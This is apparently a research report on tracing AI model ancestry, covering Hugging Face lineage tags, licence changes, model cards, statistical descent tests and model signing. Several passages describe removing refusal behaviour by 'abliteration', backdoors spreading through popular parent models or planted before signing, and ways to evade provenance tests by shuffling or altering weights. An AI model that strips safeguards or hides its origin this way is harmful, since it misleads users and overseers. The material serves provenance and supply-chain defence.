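An uploader can tag a model with the name of its parent and the method of adaptation, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for 1.86 million models in 2025 and linked each declared parent to its children. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links, or about one for every ten models. The other models include original base models, other kinds of derivatives, and fine-tuned models whose uploaders left out the tag. The tags alone cannot distinguish an original base model from an untagged fine-tuned one.

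One of the trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned models and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18 have children of their own.

Most families are wide and shallow like this one. The paper's counts imply that about 21% of the fine-tuned models with a declared parent also had a declared grandparent, and about 6% had a great-grandparent, although the longest chains ran to nearly 40 generations. A few parents account for a large share of the children. The fine-tuning trees contain 119.8 million pairs of siblings, an average of roughly 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model. A backdoor in one very popular parent could therefore reach thousands of derivatives in a single generation, if it survived their training.

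### How to measure family resemblance

Laufer and colleagues also asked whether relatives resemble each other. They compared the models' metadata (the tags for licence, language, task and so on), and did not compare weights or behaviour. Each model becomes a list of numbers, one per term, equal to how often the term appears multiplied by how rare it is across all models. The similarity of two models with lists u and v is

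u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they share no terms.

Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If models changed at random, they should resemble their parent more than their siblings, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models tend to change in the same directions.

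Tags that name a model's parent may partly explain why siblings look more like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent has two tags, each found on half of all models, so each has a weight of 2. Its two children keep both tags and add a third that names the parent. If one model in ten has that third tag, its weight is 10. The children's similarity to each other is then 1, but their similarity to the parent is only 0.27. Unless the researchers removed the parent tags first, those tags would make siblings look closer. The pattern also appeared in the text of model cards, the pages that describe each model, but boilerplate inserted by training software could have a similar effect there.

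### Licences loosen from parent to child

The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it forbids certain uses. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms.

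Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many licence changes as possible from parent to child model ran down the ranking, and 84% did. That is well above the share expected if the changes were random, which would be somewhat more than half because the ranking was chosen to fit the data. Some uploaders may have had permission to relicense, and others may have picked the wrong licence from a menu. Either way, a company that reads only the child's licence could miss obligations that still apply to the parent's weights.

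Licence terms can also disappear when a developer builds a model into software, since the software has its own licence and the developer may not declare which model it contains. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jewitt and colleagues on licences that change between platforms. In the 2026 paper's own survey, 23% of people who build software with public models named licence violations among their three main worries, compared with 14% of people who publish models.

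### Documentation gets thinner

Two-thirds of the 1.86 million models had a model card. Models in family trees almost always had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters, whose training software can generate a card automatically.

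Uploaders also listed fewer languages for derived models than for their parent models, usually keeping or adding English. This is consistent with the experiments in which fine-tuning damaged multilingual ability, but it is weak evidence of such damage, because an uploader who tested only English might list only English even if the model still handles other languages.

A short model card can still contain what a buyer needs, so Han and Takahashi (2026) examined the content of cards in *Safety Direction Adapter*. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters made from four small base models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They kept the cards with words related to fine-tuning or safety, then had a Llama model judge whether each documented the task, the training method, the dataset and anything about safety. They did the same for derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative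 of the hospital's model.

| | Four small base models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives collected | 2,688 | 3,353 |
| Cards kept by the word filter | 1,298 | 2,322 |
| Task documented | 1,067 | 1,878 |
| Method documented | 1,060 | 2,085 |
| Dataset documented | 362 | 815 |
| Safety documented | 147 | 324 |
| All four documented | 65 | 213 |

Among the small models' cards that passed the filter, 28% documented the dataset and 11% mentioned safety. If the discarded cards did neither, the shares fall to 13% and 5% of all 2,688 derivatives. The true shares are probably somewhere in between. The safety criterion was also broad, since Han and Takahashi's examples show that a card could meet it by announcing that its creator had removed the model's refusals.

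### What people download

Most public models are rarely downloaded. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted each user's downloads of a model at most once a day. More than half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they accounted for 2.4% of downloads.

Longpre and colleagues hired people to read the cards, papers and code for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads, and work out how each model was made. This partly checked the tags, though the readers still depended on what publishers had disclosed. Fine-tuned models received 21% of the downloads in this sample, models with additional pretraining 16% and quantized copies 4%, so derivatives received at least 41%. The share for models adapted two or more times is less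 clear, because the paper reports 7% but its separate figures for second-round pretraining, LoRA-style training and fine-tuning add up to 16%.

Quantized copies rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A hospital that wanted M42's model in 4-bit form might therefore get it from a group that had no part in training or testing it.

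The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 and earlier to about 40% in 2025. Some of that fall may come from how Longpre and colleagues classified derivatives. Their annotators considered only the data used for the adaptation, and were told to mark a derivative as "not disclosed" if its publisher mentioned no additional data. A quantized copy may have none to mention. If the annotators marked every quantized copy this way, the growth in quantization would explain only about 12 of the 33 percentage points by which the "not disclosed" share rose.

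### What publishers provide and users look for

Ajibode and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. The most common reason for gaps was lack of time, which 64% said was often or always a problem. Far fewer cited trade secrets or competition.

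Users may also look in the wrong place for information that exists. Publishers and users gave significantly different answers about where 16 of 20 kinds of information belong. Most publishers put training settings in the README file, for instance, while 42% of users expected a separate configuration file. Other disagreements may be mostly about terminology. Publishers said they put test results in the README and users expected them in the model card, but on Hugging Face the two are normally the same file.

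Only 28% of publishers and 31% of users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. To verify a base model, 60% of publishers and 40% of users relied on tags and model cards, while only 24% of publishers and 15% of users inspected the weights or did another technical audit. The most common obstacles were undocumented base models and information scattered across several sites.

These percentages are rough. With so few publishers, the 28% could be off by about 12 points in either direction by chance. Only about 7% of invited publishers and 5% of invited users took part, and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer, so tracing is probably even rarer than the survey results indicate.

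### Models advertised without safeguards

Some uploaders advertise that their models have lost safety behaviour. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Abliteration removes the part of a model's internal signals that largely controls refusal. Hugging Face forbids models designed for cyberattacks. In October it took down one that its creator had marketed for that purpose, but similar models were still available in November.

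The 6,500 labelled models make up only about 0.2% of the repository. This share is a poor estimate of how many models have weak safeguards, because it leaves out every model that lost refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning. The label can also overstate how much safety a model has lost. Han and Takahashi found that an "abliterated" version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original, while a derivative trained to write code lost 3.1 points and one trained to call software functions lost 5.7. However, every model in the test had a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage.

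### Missing and false parents

Nearly all of these lineage findings depend on uploaders naming the right parent. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only declared links, and they do not estimate how many are missing or false. In their tree for IBM's Granite, all 128 models below the second generation descend from two of the 18 direct derivatives. If the publishers of those two had left out the parent tag, the tree would shrink from 147 models to 17, and the other 130 would appear to belong to two unrelated families.

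Uploaders probably do not omit tags at random. Someone who has broken the parent model's licence has a reason not to name the parent, so the 15% rate of licence changes could be too low. False tags could also make it too high. If one declared link in twenty were false, and unrelated models had different licences 70% of the time, false links would contribute 3.5 of the 15 percentage points. Hugging Face has also changed its forms, so an apparent trend in the tags may partly reflect changes in what the site asked for.

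In their census, Han and Takahashi dropped 12 of the 1,298 filtered cards before the final count, either because the judge model ran out of memory or because the parent tags did not match. They therefore caught mismatches in fewer than 1% of the filtered cards, but they could have missed false tags that did not contradict anything else on the page.

Comparing a derivative with the wrong parent can reverse the apparent effect of training. One derivative in their tests, Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO, was trained on a content-safety dataset, yet it scored 14.2 points lower on safety than Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model they compared it with. The derivative's name omits "Instruct", so its parent may be Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's version without instruction training, which scored 17.5 points below the Instruct version. If so, the training raised the safety score by 3.3 points. M42's documentation leaves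 the same doubt about the hospital's model, and comparing the derivative's weights with those of both candidates might resolve it.

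## Statistical tests of whether one model descends from another

M42's documentation doesn't settle whether the hospital's model descends from Llama 3 8B or its Instruct version, and an uploader can tag any model with a false parent. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests that infer ancestry from the models themselves. The best tests based on weights almost never identify unrelated models as related. Tests based only on replies also work on hosted models, but unrelated models can give similar replies.

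### Why reordering gives an exact p-value

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights. Two models trained on the same data can therefore be independent, and so can a teacher and a student that learned from the teacher's replies but started from its own randomly drawn weights. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its parent, and two models derived from the same parent are not independent of each other.

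The test relies on a network's hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of a layer's inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The layer adds up the results from all its units. Because the order of a sum doesn't matter, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the model's replies.

The order of a network's units carries information about ancestry. Random initialisation and the usual training methods treat all positions alike, so the units of a new network could just as easily have ended up in any other order. If two models are independent, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so unit 17 in a child still resembles unit 17 in its parent.

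Suppose two models each have a layer with three units and one incoming weight per unit. The weights are 2, 5 and 9 in the first model and 2.1, 4.8 and 9.2 in the second. The squared distance between the two lists is 0.09. Swapping the first model's first two units raises it to 16.29.

Real layers have thousands of units, and the test works like this:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are as they stand.
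2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 99 shuffled copies.
4. Rank the real pairing among all 100 scores.

Suppose the real pairing scores 0.98 and the best of the 99 shuffled copies scores 0.03. If the models were independent, the real pairing would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Its chance of coming first would be 1 in 100, so the p-value is 0.01. If it had come fourth, the p-value would be 0.04.

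This p-value is exact whatever data the developers used, provided only that the first model's training treated all positions alike. It requires no assumption about how the second model was trained, so Meta could test a suspicious upload without trusting the uploader.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version from Zhu and colleagues pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle, so a formula gives the p-value directly. Combining results from separate layers can give a single, much smaller p-value.

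The tests covered 21 public models with the same design as Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the faster version of the test gave extremely small p-values for all of them. Several were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to store accurately. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through about 750 billion tokens of further training, over 500 times as many as M42 used.

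Comparing the models' predictions was less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, yet its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of Amber, an unrelated model.

Very small p-values make it practical to search a whole repository, where a 1% false-alarm rate would produce thousands of false matches. Across the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, an exact test with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ would raise 0.0002 false alarms on average.

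### What is lost in resisting disguise

Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model's replies would stay the same, but its units would no longer be in the same positions as the original model's, so the exact test would probably not detect the link.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for this case. Most current language models have gated layers, in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. Moving one set to a new position without the other would probably change the model's replies. The test therefore matches the units of the two models twice, first using the signals from one set of weights and then using those from the other. If someone disguised a copy by moving unit 17 to position 802, both matchings should pair unit 17 with unit 802. In independent models, the two matchings should agree only by chance.

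The new score can't be treated as an exact p-value, because nobody has proved how it behaves for independent models. Zhu and colleagues checked it on 141 independent pairs, and the scores were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. The scores for all the related pairs were practically zero. These results are strong evidence that the score works for models like these, but they don't guarantee that it will work for a new kind of model.

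In one experiment, two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights were compared at four points in training. The test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would be a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the four comparisons were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value this low, so the result doesn't discredit the test. But it does show that a claim of descent should rest on a far smaller p-value.

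A more determined thief might retrain part of the model. Zhu and colleagues replaced one of the 32 feed-forward layers in Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2, with a layer twice as wide, trained from scratch to do the same job. They did this separately for each layer, and the test detected the relationship every time. They did not replace all the layers at once, which would be a harder case.

### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.2

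The second test can also show which parts of a model came from which parts of another. Meta had disclosed that it made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, meaning it removed parts of the model and trained what remained. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B, and counted a score below 0.0001 as a match. If the score behaves like a p-value, those 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches.

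The matches indicated which blocks Meta had kept. Within the first block, the smaller model's 8,192 hidden units appeared to come from throughout the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192. Meta had already disclosed the ancestry, so this is a good check on the method.

These tests cannot determine which of two related models descends from the other, or whether both descend from a third. They would link M42's model to both Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version, because all three derive from the same initial weights.

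Distance between weights could help the hospital decide whether M42 started from Instruct or the base model. Suppose Meta's instruction training moved the weights 3 units and M42's training moved them 4 units at right angles to that. If M42 started from Instruct, its model is 4 units from Instruct and 5 from the base model. If it started from the base model, its model is 4 units from the base model and 5 from Instruct. Both companies trained the model to follow instructions, so their changes may overlap, but only a substantial overlap would reverse the order.

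Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that linking models by weight distance recovered every parent-child link in their test trees, but did not show which model in each pair was the parent. They trained all the models in each tree with the same settings, which made the task easier than it would be with public models.

### Separating ancestry from imitation

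In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) describe a score that distinguishes descent from distillation. The score is high for models with shared weights and close to zero for student models trained from scratch.

Their method uses a feature of modern networks called a residual connection. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. If W_in is the matrix of weights leading into a block's hidden units and W_out is the matrix leading out, the method multiplies them:

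M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the hidden units changes both matrices but not their product. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the product unchanged, so neither way of disguising a model's origin affects the score.

Training gives these products a similar diagonal pattern even in unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry and compare what is left. Take two products:

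A = [5, 1; −1, 5] and B = [5, 1; 1, 5]

The matrices [5, 1; −1, 5] and [5, 1; 1, 5] have a cosine similarity of 50/52, or about 0.96. Subtracting 5 from the diagonal entries leaves [0, 1; −1, 0] and [0, 1; 1, 0], whose similarity is 0, so the apparent resemblance came entirely from the diagonal.

The correction mattered much less in the experiments. It reduced the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015, but the uncorrected score already separated related from unrelated models perfectly.

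The main language-model benchmark used small networks with about 30 million weights. Compressed copies scored at least 0.999, fine-tuned models about 0.98 and pruned models at least 0.855. Distilled students and independently trained models all scored 0.004 or less. The distilled students were a weak test of imitation, because they chose the same next token as their teacher only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. But a student that imitated its teacher more closely would probably also score near zero, because a student that starts from fresh weights has no obvious way to acquire the teacher's weight pattern.

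Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models. Two close derivatives scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. The paper's text gives scores below 0.00005 for all seven unrelated models, but its table lists one at 0.0004. CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times even that larger figure. The statistical evidence is much weaker than this gap suggests, because with only seven unrelated models for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125.

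The score requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it does not show which came first. It may also be possible to evade the test. Thakur and Khoury changed the weights of a small test network to lower the score while trying to preserve the network's behaviour. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%. They did not try this on a language model, where the increase in error could be quite different.

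### Comparing replies

The hospital could not run any of these tests on a hosted chatbot because it would not have the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that needs only the first token of each reply.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. The prompts are unfinished sentences without an obvious next word, because most models would complete a phrase like "To be or not to" in the same way. The tester then counts how often the suspect gives the same next word as each of the other models.

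Suppose a suspect model agrees with its possible parent on 52% of 1,000 prompts, and with three control models on 46%, 44% and 41%. The smallest gap, 52% against 46%, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The other two p-values are smaller.

Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. All three p-values meet their thresholds here, so the suspect model counts as a derivative under this test.

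The p-values show that the suspect agrees with one model more than with the controls, but they don't establish that it descends from that model. The two could also agree because they trained on similar data. For example, two independently developed medical models might agree more with each other than with controls that were all general-purpose models.

Experiments by Nikolić and colleagues confirm that the choice of controls matters. The experiments covered more than 600 public models from two collections, with up to 4 billion weights per model. With 3,000 prompts and all available controls, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true relationships (recall). With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other.

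In the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test detected weaker similarities, some of which were not due to descent.

### When the prompt format decides the result

A chatbot usually receives a user's question wrapped in a template, often with standing instructions from the developer, while a base model receives the bare text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) found that this difference can ruin a test based on next tokens.

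In a test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models in seven families, the method of Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing, when each model was prompted with its recommended chat template. The AUC rose to 0.988 when every model received bare text without the template. A hospital that can reach a model only through a chat window may be unable to remove the template.

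Zhang and colleagues' proposed method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions so that small changes in wording matter less. It keeps questions that the source model gets wrong, because capable models tend to agree on the right answers. The source model must choose the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The method selects 40 questions from 3,000 candidates.

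The tester then asks the suspect each question with the four options in four different orders and counts how many of the 160 answers match. In one example, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the source, its instruction-tuned derivative chose the same option as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On random questions the figures were 32 and 21, so selecting the questions widened the gap between the two models from 11 to 29.

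Across all 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or altered how the model selected its words.

The benchmark deliberately includes some difficult cases, known as hard negatives. Three of the seven families come from Qwen models that were trained separately but have similar designs and training recipes, so a test that only recognised Alibaba's style would wrongly link them. Comparisons between these three families make up 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, six of the 672 pairs could be wrongly linked, and if all six were Qwen pairs, the rate for those pairs would be about 6%. The 1% figure is therefore not a reliable guide for an investigator comparing two similar models from one company.

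When the tests used only bare text, the older test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, whose AUC was 0.965, but Stemma found more related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best choice depends on whether the tester controls the prompt format and how much harm a false accusation would do.

Another weakness of Stemma is that its questions come from MMLU, a public set of exam questions, so someone who knew the method could train a stolen model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues do not test this kind of evasion, but they suggest private questions as a partial defence.

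### Similar replies without a shared ancestor

Shared training data can make models look as closely related as shared weights do. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared their 20 most likely next tokens, read from a layer near the end of each network. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1 and subtracted the overlap expected from shared vocabulary alone.

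Pairs of models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity score of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their base models and 0.17 for pairs with no known relationship. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, so they are not good evidence that shared data produces more similarity than shared weights. But they are close enough to undermine the claim that very similar output proves descent.

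The result held across developers and architectures. Wu and colleagues found high similarity among models that three organisations had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. One of them, RWKV, has a substantially different architecture from the others.

The same method was less accurate at identifying a specific parent. When Wu and colleagues used it to look for the base models of five DeepSeek-R1 derivatives among 33 candidates, it ranked the correct base in the top two every time but first only once. For the derivative of Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked the Instruct version above the true base. The hospital has to choose between the same kinds of candidates and has the weights, so it would be unwise to settle the question from outputs.

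In the one case where the output test ranked the correct base first, it chose the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B. A comparison based on model size and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) would have selected the general-purpose version instead.

### Returning several possible ancestors

An investigator often has a long list of possible parents. Testing 50 unrelated candidates separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false match about 92% of the time if the tests were independent. A model may also have more than one ancestor on the list, such as a parent and a grandparent.

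In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test all the candidate models together and return a set of possible ancestors. They measure the average distance between each candidate's replies and the suspect model's. Suppose five candidates have distances of 0.30, 0.42, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. The first is unusually close, so the method moves it into the set and tests the other four. The candidate at 0.42 now stands out and joins the set. The remaining three distances are too similar to tell apart, so the method stops with two possible ancestors.

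The method tests whether a candidate stands out by randomly swapping the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and recalculating the result many times. If the swapped data rarely produces a candidate as unusually close as the one observed, the method adds the observed candidate to the set.

Qiu and colleagues state a guarantee that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This can hold only if ancestors reply more like the suspect than unrelated models do. If heavy retraining erased that similarity, the method would miss the ancestor however many prompts the tester used.

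Qiu and colleagues got good results on 455 public models with up to 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. These tests used 100,000 prompts by default, compared with 3,000 in the earlier method, although some settings needed only about 15,000. Qiu and colleagues mention merging as one reason a model may have several ancestors, but they built their two-ancestor cases from chains of successive derivatives, so their success rate may not carry over to merged models.

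They also suggest using the method's p-value to defend a developer against a false accusation. A high p-value means that no candidate stood out, which is weak evidence of independence because a test with too few prompts could give the same result. The accused developer would also need to show that the test could have detected a real relationship.

### Working out who came first

Similarity between two models is symmetric, so it cannot show which one descends from the other. The direction matters because a child can inherit its parent's flaws, but flaws introduced in the child cannot affect the parent. Ogawa and colleagues propose inferring the direction from the probabilities that each model assigns to examples from known fine-tuning tasks.

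Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and its children partly keep that increase. Ogawa and colleagues calculate the average change in log-probability for each task when going from a possible parent f to a model m. They then score the possible relationship as

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ is the second largest and δ_min is the lowest. A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, the one used to make the child, so its score should be high.

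In a hypothetical example, training a base model B on mathematics produces M, and training M on summarisation produces S. The first step raises the log-probability of mathematics examples by 0.5, and the second raises the log-probability of summaries by 0.3.

| Possible relationship | Change in mathematics | Change in summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is the parent of S | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
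| B is the parent of S | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
| S is the parent of M | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

M is the best candidate for the parent of S, which is correct. The full method scores every possible link and selects the tree with the highest total.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees, most with seven models. On average, the method chose the right parent 74% of the time with the training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same tasks. Choosing at random would succeed about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. For trees that started from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without the training examples was only 23%, worse than the 33% from assuming that every model came directly from the base.

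In the main experiments, the tester also had information that an outside investigator may lack. The tester knew the original base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, had every model in the tree, and could get the probability each model gave to any chosen text. A hosted service that returns only its own replies does not provide those probabilities. For now, the method is better suited to checking a contractor's account of its work than to investigating an unknown model.

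### How the methods compare

"Distillation" refers to two different training procedures in these tests. Thakur and Khoury trained their student models from newly initialized weights, so a correct weight test should classify them as unrelated to the teacher. The distilled models in Stemma's benchmark started with a base model's weights and then learned from a teacher's output, so they are related to the base. A high detection rate on these models is therefore not evidence that the test can identify the teacher.

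| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Largest model tested (weights) | Merging, distillation and disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Both models' weights | Exact p-value | 70 billion | Shuffling hidden units defeats it |
| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Weights and internal signals | None proved; behaves like a p-value | 8 billion | Survives shuffling and the retraining of single layers |
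| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights, same depth and width | Limited by the number of unrelated models | 8 billion | Detected merges in small networks; students trained from scratch score near zero; survives shuffling, but a targeted attack worked on a small network |
| Nikolić and colleagues | First token of each reply | Limits false claims of extra similarity, not of descent | 4 billion in the original tests | Deliberate evasion not tested |
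| Zhang and colleagues | Suspect's replies; source model's token scores | None | 14 billion | AUC of 0.967 on a mix that included merged and distilled derivatives; deliberate evasion not tested |
| Qiu and colleagues | Replies | Limits missed ancestors as prompts increase | 3 billion | Two-ancestor tests used chains, not merges |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities for chosen text | None | 8 billion | Excludes merging |
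| Wu and colleagues | Internal signals or likeliest next tokens | None | 32 billion | Correct base in the top two for all five distilled models |

The AUC figures in these papers are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and unrelated pairs. The retest by Zhang and colleagues shows how much these choices can matter. For a downloaded model, the weight tests are the better choice, and an investigator who suspects disguise should use one that survives shuffling. An output test is more useful for deciding which models to investigate further than for proving where one came from.

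### Disputes over undeclared parents

Miqu-70B is a rare case in which a strong test independently confirmed a developer's admission. The model leaked online in early 2024, and people suspected that it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged the leak and said that the company had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared its weights with those of Llama 2 70B and got a p-value too small for their software to store accurately. Two unrelated models of the same size gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539.

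The 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model was harder to resolve. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon and colleagues found that the spread of the model's attention weights varied from layer to layer in much the same way as in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. It said that some of the code drew on open-source work and that it had followed the licences.

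A high correlation between two such patterns is weaker evidence of descent than a match between thousands of the models' individual hidden units would have been. Unrelated models may develop similar patterns because developers train them in similar ways, as happened with the diagonal pattern that Thakur and Khoury had to remove. The accusers needed a convincing estimate of how often unrelated models would look this similar. The public exchange did not settle whether Pangu descended from Qwen.

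In 2026, Cursor, the company behind a coding tool of the same name, launched its Composer 2 model without saying which model it was built from. A user then noticed an internal model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi, so no lineage test was needed. It stressed, however, that most of the computing behind the final model had gone into its own further training. Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorised.

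Outsiders would have struggled to prove statistically that Composer descends from Kimi. Cursor had not released Composer's weights, which ruled out the strongest tests, and Kimi has about a trillion weights, roughly 70 times as many as the largest model in Stemma's benchmark.

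## Signatures, component lists and proofs about training data

Ancestry tests infer a model's origins from the finished model. A developer could make most of them unnecessary by recording, while it builds the model, which files it started from and which data it used. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the record since, but checking that the developer recorded the truth is harder, especially about training data.

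### How model signing works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. If M42 used it for the hospital's model, the process would go like this:

1. M42's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
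2. The software lists the file names and their hashes in one document, called a manifest.
3. M42 signs the manifest with a secret key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. A public log records that M42 signed something. Its operator can add entries but can't quietly remove them.
5. Before loading the model, the hospital's software checks the signature, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest.

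*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why the signature covers the whole list. If M42 signed each file separately, a user could end up with validly signed files that don't belong together. Separate hashes within the list are useful because a computer can calculate them in parallel and a user can check only the files they need.

The log is optional and comes with Sigstore, a signing service that replaces the long-lived secret key with a login. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model, so there is no permanent key to steal. The log keeps the certificate and signature, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

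M42 can also use the log to discover that someone else has signed a model in its name, but only if it checks. The project page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

### One altered byte

The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins with 185f8db3. A one-byte change also changes the hash of a 16-gigabyte model. If an intruder at a download site changes one byte of M42's weights, the file's hash will no longer match the manifest, and the hospital's software will not load the model.

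The intruder could also replace the hash in the manifest, but then M42's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest with their own key, that signature would be valid, so the hospital has to configure its software to accept only signatures from M42.

A harmful model can pass a signature check. If an M42 employee planted a backdoor before signing, every hash would still match. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. Even the earlier signature does not protect against tampering during training. CoSAI also acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

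M42's signature would not cover a 4-bit copy either. Whoever compressed the model would have to sign the copy, and the hospital would have to decide whether to trust them.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. The signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that the file is the one NVIDIA published, but a customer needs a signature or hash from Meta to check that it matches Meta's original.

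Nvidia also tells customers to download the certificate for checking signatures from an NGC web address. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice, but a new customer might not.

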